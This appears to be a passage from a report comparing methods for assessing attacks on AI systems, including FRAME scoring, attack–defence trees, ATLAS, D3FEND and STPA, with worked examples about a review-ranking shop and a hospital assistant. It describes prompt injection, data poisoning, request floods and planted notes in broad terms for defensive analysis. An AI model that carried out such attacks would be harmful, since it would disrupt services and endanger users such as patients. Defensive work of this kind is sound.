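In the review-scoring system, the attack that uses delays to find slow reviews scored 2.849. Shapira and colleagues keep the owner's answers confidential, so the inputs below are invented to give a similar result. The conditions and formulas come from FRAME.

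| Step | Invented input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed measurements of each review, such as its length | None, so 1.0 | |
| Checks on new reviews | Basic, so 0.5 | |
| Access to timing information | Hard, so 0.25 | |
| Posting reviews | Very easy, so 1.0 | 1.0 × 0.5 × 0.25 × 1.0 = 0.125 |
| Adjusted feasibility | Other attacks range from 0.001 to 0.25 | log(125) ÷ log(250) = 0.87 |
| Likelihood | Success rate of 0.65, no physical version | 0.87 × 0.65 = 0.57 |
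| Impact | Slow processing of some reviews, severity 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score | | 0.57 × 0.5 × 10 = about 2.8 |

Many other inputs would give the same score. If the attack were half as likely but would stop the shop completely (a severity of 1.0), the score would still be about 2.8. The owner might accept the first risk but buy a backup system for the second, so the likelihood and impact are worth keeping alongside the score.

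When an attack has several impacts, FRAME says the total should rise with their number and severity, but its published formula multiplies the values of (1 − severity), so the total falls. The formula is presumably missing a "1 −" at the front. With that correction, three impacts of severity 0.5 would give 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875. Poisoning attacks on availability have three impacts: more computation for all inputs, more computation during training, and wrong answers for all inputs. FRAME thus combines the network engineer's idea of availability, which concerns computation, with the machine-learning researcher's, which concerns correct answers.

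The main advantage of scoring over a fixed list of categories is that it can rank the same kind of attack differently in different systems. The shop's staff considered slowdowns less serious than misleading reviews, because users or administrators would soon notice a delay. FRAME ranked attacks on availability highly for a system that directs satellite beams, where a delay can interrupt communications.

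The evidence for FRAME is encouraging but weak. Shapira and colleagues applied it to six real systems, and three experts rated its overall accuracy 9 out of 10 on average. The systems' developers also agreed with its main results. But both groups saw FRAME's ranking before they judged it, which may have influenced them, and nobody attacked the systems to check the scores.

FRAME's scores for disruption are probably less reliable than its other scores, because only 4% of the records in its database concern availability. Among attacks on systems that process language, 94% concern integrity and most of the rest concern privacy. The review-scoring system processes text, so FRAME probably had to estimate the success of slowdown attacks from experiments on other kinds of system. The database also contains errors, because a language model extracted the records from research papers. A manual check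 of 50 records found an average accuracy of 0.8.

FRAME also has no entry for an ordinary flood of requests. The experts suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, since a monitoring system might notice attacks that need many. Using FRAME takes fairly little effort, because everything after the questionnaire is automatic. But the questionnaire has 33 questions, and the owner has to complete it again for each model and each type of attacker.

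### Single techniques don't show how an attack fits together

An attacker could disrupt the hospital assistant without sending it any requests, by flooding an outside service it relies on, such as a translation service, with requests. The assistant would then wait for a reply that never comes, and a doctor who needs a patient's record would wait too. An analyst who considered only attacks on the language model would miss this, even though each step is familiar.

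Nagaraja and Bahsi use attack–defence trees to connect such steps. The attacker's goal is at the top of the tree, and the branches below show different ways to achieve it. Most branches have two stages, a weakness and the attack that exploits it. The analyst then attaches defences to the stages they would make harder.

One of the study's three trees concerns disrupting access to patients' records. Its seven branches are floods of prompts, abuse of the software that coordinates the assistant's tasks, exhaustion of memory or computing power, attacks on outside services, prompt injection, tampering with the model, and abuse of access controls.

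To score a branch, Nagaraja and Bahsi use the part of CVSS that measures how easy a flaw is to exploit:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each factor is larger when the attack is easier. An attack that works over the internet, needs no special conditions or account, and doesn't depend on a mistake by a user gets 3.89, the highest possible value. If the attacker needs an ordinary user account, the value falls to 2.84.

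The attacker needs only one weakness to get through the first stage, so the easiest one to exploit determines that stage's score. The attacker must also complete the second stage, so the harder of the two stages determines the score for the whole branch. The seven branches share the five weaknesses below. The last column shows a hypothetical example in which the hospital starts requiring an account in the two easiest cases.

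| Weakness | Exploitability in the study | After requiring an account |
|---|---|---|
| Poor authentication | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| Connections to other software without usage limits | 3.89 | 2.84 |
| No limit on the number of queries | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| No checks on inputs | 2.84 | 2.84 |
| Poor management of user sessions | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Easiest opening | 3.89 | 2.84 |

For six of the branches, the attack itself also scores 3.89. Adding a fixed 3.60 for a serious loss of availability gives 7.5 out of 10. In the hypothetical example, all six would fall to 6.5 because they share the same openings. Fixing authentication alone would not lower the scores, since the attacker could use the unlimited connections instead. This is useful to know before paying for a new login system, and a defender could not learn it from a list of separate techniques.

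The scores are much less useful for deciding which branch to worry about. Six of the seven are tied, and the exception is the flood of prompts, at 6.5, which is surprising for the simplest attack on the list. That score depends on a single software flaw that Nagaraja and Bahsi chose to represent flooding. The flaw had no official score under their version of CVSS, so they derived one. They acknowledge that this version cannot represent rising costs or agents that call tools in a loop, and they recommend using the scores mainly to compare defences.

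Even for comparing defences, the scores have a serious gap. Nagaraja and Bahsi give no credit for monitoring, because an alarm doesn't make the attack harder, but early detection can prevent most of the damage from disruption. The tree's score would be the same with or without a spending alert, even though the alert might stop a runaway agent after ten minutes instead of a weekend.

The method may also underestimate some risks. It treats an attack as hard if at least half of the openings that lead to it are hard to exploit. Nagaraja and Bahsi call it conservative to count an even split as hard, but this lowers the estimated risk, so a cautious analyst would do the opposite.

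The study rates the burden of each defence from 1 to 4, based on engineering work, new infrastructure, upkeep and inconvenience. It works through the defences only for attacks that manipulate medical advice, not for disruption. Against prompt injection, making every opening harder to exploit reduced the score from 7.5 to 5.3. Adding human approval for risky actions, which has the highest burden rating, didn't reduce it further. The scores come from a model of a hospital system, and nobody has tested them on a real one.

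ATLAS does show how steps combine, because its case studies describe whole chains of actions, as in the Storm-2139 case. These case studies are good evidence that a particular combination is possible, but they describe other people's systems, so somebody still has to work out which combinations would succeed against the hospital. Building a tree takes much more work than choosing a label, so it seems best to reserve it for the few losses that would harm the hospital most.

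### A label may not lead to a defence

MITRE publishes a separate catalogue of defences called D3FEND. It connects attacks to defences through "digital artifacts", things such as files or network traffic that an attack affects and a defence can protect. In August 2026, D3FEND had no artifacts for Denial of AI Service or Erode AI Model Integrity, so an analyst who started with either label couldn't follow the usual links to a defence.

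ATLAS does recommend defences, including limits on the number of requests and on what each request can consume. It also recommends making models more resistant to adversarial inputs, for example by training them on such inputs. That is relevant to Erode AI Model Integrity, but an analyst has to know how the attack worked before choosing this defence. If the model's errors come from poisoned data, the operator needs to find and remove that data.

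Shapira and colleagues show how a defence can help with one kind of attack but not another. They recalculated the shop's scores as if it had retrained its model on adversarial inputs. The scores of the two most serious attacks, which both manipulate the ranking of reviews, fell from 5.984 and 5.593 to 1.795 and 1.678. The two slowdown attacks stayed at 2.849 and 2.737 but moved from third and fourth place to first and second, which made them the most useful problems to work on next.

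The size of the improvement is doubtful, because FRAME multiplies the old score, which already includes a success rate, by the attack's success rate after retraining. Suppose retraining halves an attack's success rate from 60% to 30%. A score of 6.0 should then fall to 3.0, but FRAME's rule gives 1.8. Under a corrected rule, the slowdown attacks would still rise relative to the others, but perhaps not to first and second.

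Defenders can reasonably expect a taxonomy to include links to defences, and missing links are easier to fix than most of the other problems. But a link can give false confidence when the defence covers only part of a category. A limit on the number of requests, for example, addresses only one kind of Denial of AI Service.

### Starting with losses instead of attacks

Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at MIT developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a safety engineering method. Analysts start with the losses they can't accept, then look for anything that could cause them. They consider accidents as well as attacks, so they don't have to guess anyone's goal.

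For the hospital assistant, the analysis would have four steps:

1. The analysts name the losses, such as harm to a patient, and the conditions that could lead to them, such as a doctor waiting too long for a record.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. The doctor instructs the assistant, the assistant calls the records service, and the service returns a record or an error.
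3. They consider how each instruction could become unsafe.
4. They look for possible causes and decide what the system must do to prevent them.

The third step always covers the same four possibilities. The table applies them to the assistant's request for a patient's record.

| How the request could be unsafe | Example | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant doesn't make it | It relies on an old copy that lacks a new allergy | A bug in the software that stores copies | A planted note saying that the copy is current |
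| The assistant makes it when it shouldn't | It asks for thousands of records that nobody needs | A badly written task | Prompt injection |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | It waits for a translation first | The translator is down | A flood of requests to the translator |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The assistant keeps trying after an error | A network fault | A false error message |

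One defence often covers both faults and attacks. If the assistant stops after three failed attempts and shows the doctor how to open the record directly, the patient is safer whether the problem was a network fault or an attack. The hospital can add this feature without deciding whether the failure belongs under integrity or availability. It could also list an unaffordable bill among its losses, so the analysis would cover attacks that run up costs from the start.

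STPA has disadvantages too. Even a small system has many instructions, and checking four possibilities for each can take a long time. The analysts need to understand both the software and how the hospital works. The method also gives no likelihoods, so the hospital would still have to decide which problems to fix first. In the last step, the analysts could overlook an attack they had never heard of.

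Engineers have used STPA on aircraft and other safety-critical systems, which is a good reason to take it seriously. But that experience is little evidence of how many disruption attacks on AI it would find. Neither Shapira and colleagues nor Nagaraja and Bahsi compare their methods with STPA, and the table above is only an illustration.

### The case for taxonomies

Most of these methods depend on a taxonomy, and none makes taxonomies unnecessary. Nagaraja and Bahsi took the threats in their trees from an earlier STRIDE analysis and combined them with entries from ATLAS and OWASP. Shapira and colleagues drew on the NIST taxonomy and other reviews for FRAME's list of attacks. Muhammad and colleagues sorted AI failures into 29 groups before scoring any of them. STPA doesn't start with a taxonomy, but its users could consult one when looking for deliberate causes.

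The NIST taxonomy is intended mainly as a common language and a way to organise knowledge. Nagaraja and Bahsi report that companies need a common language because their security, software and machine-learning teams often don't understand each other's threats. Suppose a researcher warns a hospital's IT department about an "availability attack" on a model that reads scans. The department might check that the server is running and close the case, a dangerous mistake that a shared definition could have prevented. But the frameworks define availability differently, so the teams also have to agree on which one they are using.

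Fixed categories also let researchers combine evidence from many sources. FRAME can estimate an attack's success rate only because its database describes hundreds of different experiments in the same terms. The finding that just 4% of the records concern availability also depends on those categories. Because the database covers research papers rather than incidents, this figure shows that researchers have done little work on availability, not that attackers rarely disrupt AI systems.

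The claim that analysts do better with a checklist than without one is plausible but has less support. Microsoft's experience and the ThreatFinderAI test both support it, but neither compared people who had a list with similar people who had none. The number of threats that students missed while using STRIDE also shows that a checklist doesn't guarantee a complete analysis. Still, an analyst who has never heard of sponge examples or blocker documents is far more likely to consider them if they are on a list.

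Judged by the purposes that NIST describes, a taxonomy can leave scores, attack trees and complete defence instructions to other methods. Missing attacks and categories that depend on an attacker's unknown goal are more serious problems, because they affect how well a taxonomy classifies attacks. For example, two hospitals hit by the same flood of requests could both use ATLAS correctly and still file it under different techniques if they assumed different goals.
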